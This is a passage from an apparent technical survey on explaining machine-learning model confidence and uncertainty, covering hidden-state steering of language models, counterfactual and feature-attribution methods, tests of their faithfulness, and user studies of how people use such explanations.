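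Steering creates a counterfactual by editing the model's hidden state. Abid and colleagues similarly edited hidden states to explain mistakes on images, but they searched for the best mixture of concepts, whereas steering uses a direction fixed in advance. As with images, the counterfactual can be unrealistic. If no text would produce the hidden state $h'$, the model's reaction to it is weak evidence of how it handles real questions.

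Almost any large push will disturb the output, so experimenters compare the learned direction with random ones of the same size. Cho and colleagues steered a model with 7 billion parameters on 617 TruthfulQA questions, changing the hidden state of one layer at every token with values of $\alpha$ from −5 to 5. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push away from correctness and 52% with the strongest push towards it. The two extremes differed by 9.1 percentage points, or about 56 questions.

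A random direction lowered the error rate by only 0.8 points. A second control, a random direction with the part along the learned direction removed, lowered it by 0.3 points. In a space with thousands of dimensions that part is tiny, so the two controls are almost the same test. The half-point difference between their results gives a rough idea of the noise, and the effect of the learned direction is far larger. Five other models showed the same pattern.

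The direction therefore affects how often the model answers these questions correctly, but it may not make the model more accurate in general. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular beliefs, so a direction that made the model less likely to repeat popular beliefs would have the same effect. Steering the model on ordinary questions would help to separate these explanations, but Cho and colleagues have tested each direction only on the dataset it came from. They describe the 617 questions as held out, but they also say in their limitations that the causal tests used the training portion of each dataset, so it is unclear how independent the test was.

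Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the hidden states of five models, which reduced the probe's AUROC to about 0.5. This shows that the probe depends on the direction, but the researchers didn't measure the models' answers, so the result doesn't show whether the models depend on it too.

Kirin was less successful with steering. None of the seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights and the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, consistently improved performance on the logic questions. One direction came from training a small add-on to earn a reward for correct answers. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks the add-on did no better than a random direction of the same size. These results show that a direction can help predict correctness without offering an obvious way to increase it, though the tests were small and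 the directions came from earlier probes, so they don't rule out a modest effect.

### Steering towards confidence

Steering has a much larger effect on whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers, then the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The fifth option amounts to a reject option with no preset threshold. The models were told that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

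GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions better than the questions' difficulty or topic did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But confidence can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right and wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. A rough calculation, assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence, suggests that withholding only its least confident answers should have raised its accuracy on the rest from 63.7% to over 90%, but accuracy rose only to 69.1%.

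The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The questions were chosen by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. This margin was large for 25 questions and small for the other 25, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in correctness. The steering direction is the model's average hidden state on the first group minus its average hidden state on the second.

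They then steered the model on 500 other questions.

| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions, so steering could both raise and lower the abstention rate, which would be unlikely if it merely disrupted the model. From the extreme with the most abstention to the one with the least, the share of questions answered correctly rose by about 30 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly by about 29. If the model still answered the questions it had answered before, it was right on about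 half of the additional ones. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing but below its accuracy on the others, so steering made the model answer more often without making it better at answering.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the four answers. The design of the experiment accounts for part of this result, because Gemma always output the most probable option and so stopped abstaining exactly when one of the answers became more probable than abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues also defined the direction by the gap between these probabilities. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the direction controls the choice between answering and abstaining, but weaker evidence that a separate internal estimate of confidence drives this choice.

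The confidence that models state in words is better evidence for such an estimate. In all four models tested, stated confidence predicted abstention even after controlling for the output probabilities, though it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe on Gemma's hidden states just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in output confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. But the same hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for output confidence, so they apparently contained very little information about correctness beyond the model's confidence.

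A related experiment also found a difference between what a model will do and whether it is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe on the hidden state immediately after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would accept, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of confidence and other visible measures.

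The probe was much worse at predicting correctness than at predicting the model's verdict. In the cases where the model followed a wrong answer with a different one, the probe predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The visible measures reached 0.475, no better than guessing. The hidden state therefore contained some extra information about correctness, but far less than it contained about what the model would decide.

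### Changing only the stated confidence

Stated confidence can change without any change in accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to solve a problem, without having them solve it. They worded the request in 11 ways to draw out high or low numbers, then averaged the difference in hidden states between high and low replies to the same question, which cancels out the question's difficulty. Steering one model along the resulting direction varied its average stated confidence on mathematics problems between 18% and 86%, compared with 45% without steering.

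They then compared this kind of confidence with accuracy. One probe predicted the stated confidence and another predicted how often the model solved a problem over 50 attempts. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. But the result depends on the method. When they used differences between averages instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26, and it fell to −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. Stated confidence and accuracy have different directions, but they aren't always independent.

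Miao and Ungar use this steering to correct a model's stated confidence. The accuracy probe first estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem, and they then choose the $\alpha$ that makes the model state roughly that probability. The expected calibration error on mathematics fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for one model and from 35.1 to 3.3 for another. The correction helps someone who reads only the reply, but the information comes from the probe, and showing the user the probe's estimate would make the steering unnecessary. The steered number also adds no information about how the model reached its answer, because the researchers chose it.

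### Editing what the model has written

Editing the text avoids creating hidden states that no input could produce, and anyone can read the edit. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) edited solutions to mathematics problems this way. Four models wrote their confidence after every step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the solutions with reference answers and located the first wrong step in 2,017 of them.

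The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made these mistakes. At the first wrong step, it averaged between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Among steps at the same position in a solution, it separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

Theron then changed the confidence written at the incorrect step and let the model continue from there. When the text gave a confidence of 10% instead of 95%, the models corrected the mistake more often, by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points. Everything else in the solution stayed the same, so this is a counterfactual in the ordinary sense. It shows that the models respond to written doubt even though they rarely write any themselves.

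Adding the same written doubt to correct steps lowered the share of problems that models solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. If a model gained 22.5 points from doubt on wrong steps and lost 22.8 from doubt on correct ones, adding doubt would help only if more than half of the steps that received it were wrong. Written doubt makes a model reconsider its reasoning even when there is no mistake, so it can't replace a way of finding mistakes.

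### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

In Theron's experiment the researcher chose the edit, but a language model can also propose one. Someone gives the model an input, records its answer, and asks it to change the input as little as possible so that its answer would be different. They then give the edited input to the same model and see whether the answer changes. They do this in a new conversation because the model could otherwise simply agree with what it had just written. The test requires no true label because it compares the model only with itself.

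Suppose a language model refuses a loan to the applicant with an income of £30,000. When asked for the smallest change that would have led it to approve, it answers that the income should be £45,000. If the model still refuses at £45,000 in a new conversation, the explanation is false. If it approves, the change is sufficient but may be larger than necessary, which one can check by trying incomes in between. If the model approves at £36,000, it overstated the required rise in income by £9,000, and an applicant who relied on the explanation would wait for a larger pay rise than they needed.

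The model can make an edit that is too large or too small. A large edit is likely to change the answer but reveals little about what the answer depends on, and a very small one may not change it. Counting only changed answers therefore favors large edits, while measuring only size favors edits too small to change the answer. When the input is an income, the exact threshold at which the answer changes is easy to find. A film review or a medical history has no single scale to search along, so one can show that an edit changes the answer but rarely that it is the smallest edit that does.

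An edit needs to be tested on the model even if it looks convincing. A model that has read a great deal about lending can write a sensible edit by describing what a typical bank would want, even if its own decision depended on something else. If the edit does not change the model's answer, it is plausible but unfaithful. An edit that does change the answer could still come from general knowledge of lending. One way to check is to have a second model write edits for the first. If these are just as small and change the first model's answer just as often, the first model has shown no special knowledge of its own decisions. Similarly, a probe shows no such knowledge if another model's hidden states predict the first model's mistakes equally well.

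## Testing faithfulness without labels

A counterfactual that a language model writes itself can fail when someone runs the model on it, but one found by a search rarely does. CLUE changes an image until its entropy falls, and Joung and colleagues change one until its hit score rises. Checking afterwards that the entropy fell or the hit score rose is therefore circular. It shows that the search worked, but not that the edit identifies what had made the model uncertain or wrong. Specks that make the classifier certain about the digit on the envelope would pass this check as easily as an edit that opens the digit's top.

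Tests of other explanations can be circular too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that if a method guarantees that its feature scores add up to the change in the model's output, it trivially passes a test of whether they add up. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, propose a condition that rules out some circular tests. Once the explanation is given, the tester may not use the model's score again to choose which inputs to compare. This condition wouldn't rule out the circular test of a counterfactual, because the counterfactual is itself an input that the search chose using the model's score.

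A second classifier can provide an independent check on the edited image. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tried this with edits meant to add or remove makeup in photographs of faces. One method changed the first classifier's answer on 81% of the photographs, but the second classifier agreed with the new answer on only 33% of those. The result also depends on the choice of second classifier. When they trained new classifiers on pixel values with a different scale, agreement on one set of edited digits fell from 73% to 48%. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used six classifiers for the check, and all six ranked the competing methods in almost the same order. As with the two pedestrian counters, though, agreement between classifiers is better evidence that an edit is plausible than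 that it is faithful.

### Dividing uncertainty among features

*Uncertainty attributions* are the main alternative to counterfactuals. They give each input feature a share of the model's uncertainty and don't need a search or an edited image. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, take the outputs $y_1,\dots,y_M$ of $M$ networks, whose average is $\bar{y}$, and use their variance as the measure of uncertainty:

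$$s^2=\frac{(y_1-\bar{y})^2+\dots+(y_M-\bar{y})^2}{M}.$$

They explain each network's output separately with an ordinary attribution method, then compute how the attributions vary across the networks. If $r_{m,i}$ is what feature $i$ contributes to the output of network $m$, the explanation is the covariance matrix

$$R_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}_m(r_{m,i},\,r_{m,j}).$$

When each network's attributions add up to its output, the entries of this matrix add up to $s^2$.

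Suppose two linear networks score how much the digit on the envelope looks like a 4:

| | Openness | Curve | Slant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 7 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Network B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Slant has the same effect in every network, so it contributes no uncertainty. The effect of openness varies most. The variances of the three features add up to 10, but the variance of the output is only 4, because the network that gives openness more weight also counts the curve more heavily against the digit being a 4. The covariance between openness and curve is −3 and appears twice in the matrix, which accounts for the difference of 6.

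People usually want one number per feature. Bley and colleagues get it either by keeping only the variances (9, 1 and 0) or by splitting each covariance equally between its two features (6, −2 and 0). The first version counts the curve as a source of uncertainty, while the second counts it as reducing uncertainty. The second is right about what happens when we set the curve's contribution to zero. The outputs become 8 and 2, and their variance rises from 4 to 9.

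Even so, the first version did slightly better in their experiments. On seven regression datasets, they removed features in order of attribution and measured how quickly the uncertainty fell. With their best attribution method, the average area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.269 for the variances alone, 0.284 with the covariances included, and 0.288 when they applied the method directly to $s^2$. They suggest that covariances become unreliable as more features change.

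*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) adapts SHAP by replacing the prediction with its entropy. The features' scores then add up to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over the data. If the average were 0.10 nats, the scores of the envelope's features would add up to the remaining 0.77. The method needs a set of inputs but no true labels. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the width of a prediction interval among the features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) divides the joint uncertainty of several outputs, for forecasts with many time steps.

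### Five properties and eight measures

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, test uncertainty attributions for five properties:

- Correctness, measured by *feature flipping*. They replace features in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and track the uncertainty. A smaller area under the curve is better.
- Consistency, or repeatability. They compute the attribution several times with different random seeds and compare the results, both by cosine similarity and by the rank order of the features.
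- Continuity, or stability. They make 50 slightly altered copies of the input, keep those with nearly the same uncertainty, and find the largest relative change in the attribution for a given relative change in the input.
- Compactness. They compute the entropy of the features' shares, which is low when a few features have most of the uncertainty.
- *Conveyance*, a property they introduce. It describes how reliably uncertainty from a known source shows up in the attribution.

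Two tests measure conveyance. The first shifts one feature to four standard deviations above its average and checks whether it rises in the ranking. The score is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank, so a move from eighth place to second scores 0.75. The second compares the attribution, by cosine similarity and by rank, with a mathematical approximation of how randomness inside the network should affect it.

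The experiments used a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and the MNIST digits, with five training runs on each and 100 test inputs per run. They ran one network repeatedly with random neurons (dropout) or random connections (dropconnect) switched off, instead of training many networks. All the attributions were variances from Bley and colleagues' method, combined with different ways of explaining each forward pass. Three of these explanation methods are deterministic: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, and Input × Gradient multiplies each feature by its gradient.

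The comparison also included LIME and a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling. The sampling adds variance unrelated to the model's uncertainty, so a good measure should give these two worse scores. The table shows the results for the wine dataset with dropout.

| Measure | Better | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
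| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Instability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Entropy of the shares | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Rise of the shifted feature | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Match with approximation, cosine | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
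| Match with approximation, rank | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

SHAP's results show that stability and cosine repeatability can each mislead on their own, because both are high for explanations that barely distinguish between features. SHAP's entropy was 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 features, so it divided the uncertainty almost equally among them. Two nearly equal divisions always have a high cosine similarity, even if the order of the features is random, as the rank correlation of 0.005 indicates. An equal division also hardly changes when the input does, which probably explains why SHAP had the best stability score.

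SHAP's order was close to random, so its area is roughly what feature flipping would give for random removal. LRP's area was about 9% smaller than SHAP's with dropout and 5% smaller with dropconnect, so the order of removal had only a small effect.

The shifted feature gave a much clearer result. The average score would be 0.73 if the feature always moved to first place, about −0.65 if the order were random, and −2.02 if it always moved to last place. Compared with these values, the three deterministic methods were almost perfect, SHAP was close to random, and LIME nearly always put the shifted feature last.

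Part of this success may come from the formulas, though. Input × Gradient multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, so moving a feature from one standard deviation to four multiplies the variance of its attribution by 16 if the gradients stay the same. In a linear model, the feature's real contribution to the uncertainty grows by the same factor, but in a neural network it may not. The test also doesn't check whether the shift made the model more uncertain. If the shift didn't, a faithful attribution need not change.

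On the digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image, and every method had a negative score, between −0.14 and −0.44. These scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because falls count more than rises in the formula. A move from eighth place to second scores 0.75, but the reverse scores −3. Feature flipping hardly distinguished the methods on the digits, with areas between 0.745 and 0.749 for dropout.

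### How far the results agree

Schiller and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They used *inter-method reliability* to check whether different attribution methods do well and badly on the same inputs. The correlation between methods was below 0.5 in 12 of 16 cases. They don't regard this as a failure, since different methods may capture different aspects of the model.

A high correlation isn't necessarily good either. For feature flipping on wine, the average correlation was 0.821, even though it included SHAP and LIME, whose feature orders were hardly repeatable. The area must therefore have depended more on the input than on its explanation. On digits, the correlation was only 0.036.

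*Ranking consistency* is how consistently a measure puts the attribution methods in the same order from one input to the next, which matters more to someone choosing a method. Feature flipping scored 0.845 on wine but 0.261 on digits, and the shifted-feature test fell from 0.618 to 0.025. The match with the approximation was consistent on both datasets, at 0.787 or higher. Stability was unreliable because a few extreme inputs dominated its average.

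Schiller and colleagues directly compared measures only for conveyance. Within each attribution method, the correlation between the shifted-feature score and the match with the approximation was close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data. They conclude that the two measures provide complementary information, which is possible, but the measures would also be uncorrelated if one of them were mostly noise. The case for using several measures is stronger when we know why they disagree, as with SHAP's good stability but random order.

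### For and against removing features

Removal tests are popular because they intervene on the model and can prove an explanation wrong. If an attribution links the uncertainty to the top of the digit, but removing the top leaves the uncertainty unchanged, we have evidence against the explanation without needing to know which digit it is.

Removing a feature means putting something else in its place. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this happens even in linear models. Suppose one feature has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 5 respectively, so the second feature looks more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes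 the output twice as much for the first feature, so the first looks more important. Both results are correct, but zeroing measures how much a feature's value contributes to the output, while noise measures how sensitive the output is to the feature.

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off. Replacements that removed more information produced images less like those the model was trained on. This is a bigger problem for explaining uncertainty than for explaining predictions, because unfamiliar inputs tend to make a model uncertain. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that removing a feature can add new uncertainty. Their areas above 1 on wine suggest that this happened, if they measured uncertainty relative to its starting value.

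*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two ways to repair removal tests, retraining the model without the removed features and filling the gaps with estimated values, and adds a control that deletes the same number of features at random. Retraining needs labelled data and produces a different model from the one being explained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead allows only kinds of change that were present in the model's training. This restriction would exclude most removal tests of existing classifiers.

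I think that's a reason to keep removal tests but to report them for several replacements, always next to random removal.

### What each test can establish

Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests disagree partly because an explanation doesn't fix its own claim. Suppose an open top and a straight left side are each enough for the classifier to output 4. Keeping only the open top preserves the answer, but removing it changes nothing. The open top is sufficient but not necessary, and a test of either claim says little about the other. The available tests support four different conclusions:

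| Conclusion | Typical test | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| The score changed | Run the model on the edited input | Not needed |
| The highlighted features matter to the score | Feature flipping, with random removal as a control | Not needed unless the test involves retraining |
| The explanation recovers planted uncertainty | Add noise to a known feature, or withhold a kind of training example | Not needed for the input being explained |
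| The score tracks error | Compare the score with right and wrong answers | Needed |

A tester who plants a source of uncertainty knows roughly what the explanation should identify. Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in four small datasets, and their method gave that feature large scores. Bley and colleagues trained networks on faces without eyeglasses, and the attributions then highlighted eyeglasses as a main source of uncertainty. After further training on the missing photographs, eyeglasses contributed much less. However, this test used the 100 photographs whose uncertainty fell the most, which were the most likely to show this result. The artificial data that Antorán and colleagues used to test CLUE are another example of planted uncertainty.

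But planting something in the data doesn't guarantee that the model responds to it as expected. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added pure noise features to several datasets and found that SHAP gave them more weight on inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. The explanation may be wrong, or the model may have relied on noise for those inputs.

No test without labels can support the last conclusion. Suppose a classifier gives four images confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If it is wrong about the last two, confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it is wrong about the first two instead, the AUROC is 0. The images, hidden states and outputs are the same in both cases, so any test that uses only those gives the same result. The labels can come from other inputs, as long as they resemble the new ones.

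*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores with the loss on labelled medical data. For colorectal cancer, the average correlation with the loss was 0.70 for entropy but −0.26 for the disagreement within a group of networks, though the second figure varied widely. Even a perfectly faithful attribution of that disagreement would have been little help to a doctor trying to judge where the model was likely to be wrong.

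### Applying the tests to counterfactuals

Feature flipping needs a ranking of features, which a counterfactual doesn't provide. The closest equivalent is to undo the edit one part at a time. For example, if restoring the original slant leaves the entropy just as low, the change in slant was unnecessary. Comparing the edit with random realistic edits of the same size would show whether it lowers entropy more than chance would. Neither check is circular, because the search didn't optimise the partly undone edits or the random ones.

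Repeatability and stability are poor tests of counterfactuals. Two searches can find different edits that both make the model certain, as CLUE did for the woman in the reoffending data, and both can be accurate. An accurate explanation can also be unstable. If a tiny change to the digit on the envelope makes opening the top a shorter edit than closing it, the nearest counterfactual should switch from a 9 to a 4. Compactness is easy to measure by counting the changed features, but a short explanation can still be wrong. The comparison with a mathematical approximation applies only to Bley and colleagues' kind of attribution.

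The test that carries over best is to plant a known source of uncertainty. One could blur part of a clear digit, confirm that the entropy has risen, and check whether CLUE restores that part and leaves the rest unchanged. Artelt and colleagues ran a similar test with noisy features when they explained reject options. The equivalent for a hit score is to train a classifier with a known fault, as Abid and colleagues did with dogs in snow, then train a prober on it and check whether the edits that raise the hit score change the snow. This would need labels for training, but not for the photographs being explained.

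## What people learn from explanations of confidence

An accurate explanation of a model can still be useless to its reader. Researchers have tested whether people learn from explanations of confidence by asking them to predict what a model will do, rate their trust in it, or decide whether to accept its answers. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a clerk might know which 4s make the postal classifier uncertain and still accept its confident mistakes.

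### Predicting when the model will be certain

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on graduate students in machine learning, with ten students in each of four groups. Each of the 18 questions showed one case on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, and the students predicted whether it would be certain about a third case. Nine questions used the data on law students, and nine used the data on criminal reoffending. In one question, the uncertain case was a white man with a previous conviction, and the certain case was a black man with no previous conviction. The third case was a Hispanic man with no previous conviction, so the students had to work out whether the model's certainty depended on race or criminal record.

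The groups differed only in where the certain case came from. It was either an edit by CLUE, a similar real case that another person had picked, a random real case, or a single-step edit by local sensitivity. The students' accuracy was:

| Source of the certain case | All 18 questions | Model certain (10 questions) | Model uncertain (8 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71% | 96% |
| Another person | 62.2% | 38% | 93% |
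| Random choice | 61.7% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the questions on which the model was certain. In a pilot, a participant had paired each test case with a similar uncertain case, which made "uncertain" the natural answer. Students answered "uncertain" 83% of the time when they saw random certain cases and 59% of the time with CLUE, although that answer was right only 44% of the time. CLUE probably helps because it changes only a few features, so the pair shows which change is enough to make the model certain, while a random case usually differs in many ways at once.

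Antorán and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for CLUE against each alternative. They caution that the answers may not be independent, as their test assumes, but consider the p-values low enough to support their conclusion anyway. This is too optimistic, because the p-values match a comparison of 180 separate answers per group, although only ten people gave them. If answers by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value for CLUE against pairs chosen by people would rise from about 0.00002 to about 0.04. CLUE probably did help, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-values imply.

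CLUE's search didn't choose the third case, so this test avoids the circularity of checking that the entropy fell. It gives some evidence that the edits describe the model, as well as evidence that people can learn from them.

A smaller study used digits much like the one on the envelope. Antorán and colleagues removed 4s with closed tops and 7s with a dash through the stem from the training data, which made the model uncertain about such digits. Five students saw examples marked as certain or uncertain, then judged whether the model would be certain about new digits. They were right 67% of the time. Five others, who also saw CLUE's edits of the uncertain examples, were right 88% of the time. Each student answered ten questions, so the groups differed by about ten correct answers. Participants in both studies were not asked to judge whether the model's answer was right, so neither study shows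 whether CLUE would help a clerk decide what to do with an envelope.

### Examples and graphs of confidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, measured trust as well as understanding. They define confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so a probability of 0.79 in a two-class model counts as a confidence of 0.58. If $U(x)$ is this confidence and $T$ is a level the user asks about, their counterfactual solves

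$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+|U(x')-T| ,$$

where $U(x')$ must lie on the other side of $T$ from the original confidence and the predicted class must stay the same. CLUE doesn't have this second condition.

In one example, a logistic regression model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the person were a manager, the model would make the same prediction with 30.1% confidence. Le and colleagues showed people a table of such examples or a graph of how confidence changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

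The participants were 180 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half worked on predictions of income and half on predictions of which employees would leave a company. Each half was split into three groups of 30, which saw explanations as tables, explanations as graphs, or no explanation. Each of ten questions described three people, and participants either picked the one for whom the model would be most confident or answered "not enough information". A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2, and "not enough information" 0. Everyone then rated their trust in the model on eight items, such as how reliable and how safe it was. Those who had seen explanations also rated their satisfaction with them.

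An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), reports the size of each effect on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means that everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other.

| Outcome | Comparison | Income | Employees leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Table over no explanation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
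| | Graph over no explanation | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| | Graph over table | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Trust | Table over no explanation | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| | Graph over no explanation | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| | Graph over table | 0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.10) |
| Satisfaction | Graph over table | 0.28 | Not significant (p = 0.06) |

Tables and graphs both improved understanding in both domains, and neither was clearly better. Trust and satisfaction were higher with graphs than with tables in the income domain, but not significantly higher in the employee domain. Le and colleagues suggest that participants' prior knowledge may explain the difference between domains.

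Seeing confidence scores could explain the results for understanding more simply than the value of counterfactuals does. The group without explanations saw only the three people and the predicted class, while the other groups saw several scores for cases that differed in the feature the question was about. A plain list of cases with their scores might have helped just as much. The scoring also favoured people with any information at all, since random guessing loses an average of one point per question and declining to answer loses none.

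The trust results have a statistical problem like the one in CLUE's study. With 30 people per group, an effect of 0.21 would have a p-value of about 0.16. The reported value is below 0.001, which fits if each person's eight ratings were counted as separate observations. Graphs probably raised trust, because their effects are large enough to detect with 60 people. In the income domain, the effect of tables on trust and the advantage of graphs over tables are both doubtful.

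Participants also explained their choices, and some had tried to match the counterfactual example instead of using it as evidence of a trend. In one question, the options were daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that an employee would leave when their pay was lower, so the correct answer was 200. One participant, who had seen an example with a rate of 400 and a high confidence, chose 247 because it was closest to 400. Others declined to answer because the example was about a sales representative and the question was about a laboratory technician. People who saw graphs noticed trends more easily, but many would not extend a trend beyond the range the graph covered.

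### Trust when the model is wrong

When nobody knows the true label, higher trust is useful only if it raises people's acceptance rate for right answers more than for wrong ones. Suppose a clerk accepts 70% of the classifier's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by ten points. If the classifier reads 80 of 100 envelopes correctly, the clerk accepts eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. If it reads 50 of 100 difficult envelopes correctly, the clerk accepts five more of each. The postal service could get the same result without explanations by telling clerks to accept more answers.

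The study by Le and colleagues can't show whether trust rose equally for right and wrong predictions, because participants rated the model only once, at the end. The task also gave them no information about how often the model was right, so their higher trust had no basis in its accuracy. Le and colleagues left decision-making to future work, and CLUE's study measured neither trust nor decisions.

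### Accepting right and wrong advice

Two experiments from 2026 separate right advice from wrong advice, though both concern language models and neither uses counterfactuals. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked factual claims with the help of a 14-billion-parameter model. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw the verdict and percentage repeated in a sentence.

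The uncertainty explanations listed passages that agreed or conflicted with one another or with the claim, along with whether each raised or lowered the model's certainty. For example, the model was only 31% certain of its "false" verdict on the claim that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them. The explanation listed one passage that contradicted the claim and two whose wording matched it. These explanations came from a method introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which is also called CLUE but is unrelated to the method of Antorán and colleagues. In an earlier evaluation, people ranked its explanations as slightly more helpful than those from an ordinary prompt.

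For each of eight claims, participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. Four of the verdicts were wrong.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw red highlighting on the words the model was least certain about. These displays show where the model is uncertain but not why. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer.

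| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| | Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| | Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
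| | Scores for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The last column matters most, because it measures how well people told right advice from wrong. Explaining the uncertainty raised this score by two points compared with no explanation, well within the noise. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the experiment with a direct test of how often the three groups accepted wrong advice, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.31). The explanations could still have had an effect, since a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported test runs from 13 points less acceptance of wrong advice to 6 points more.

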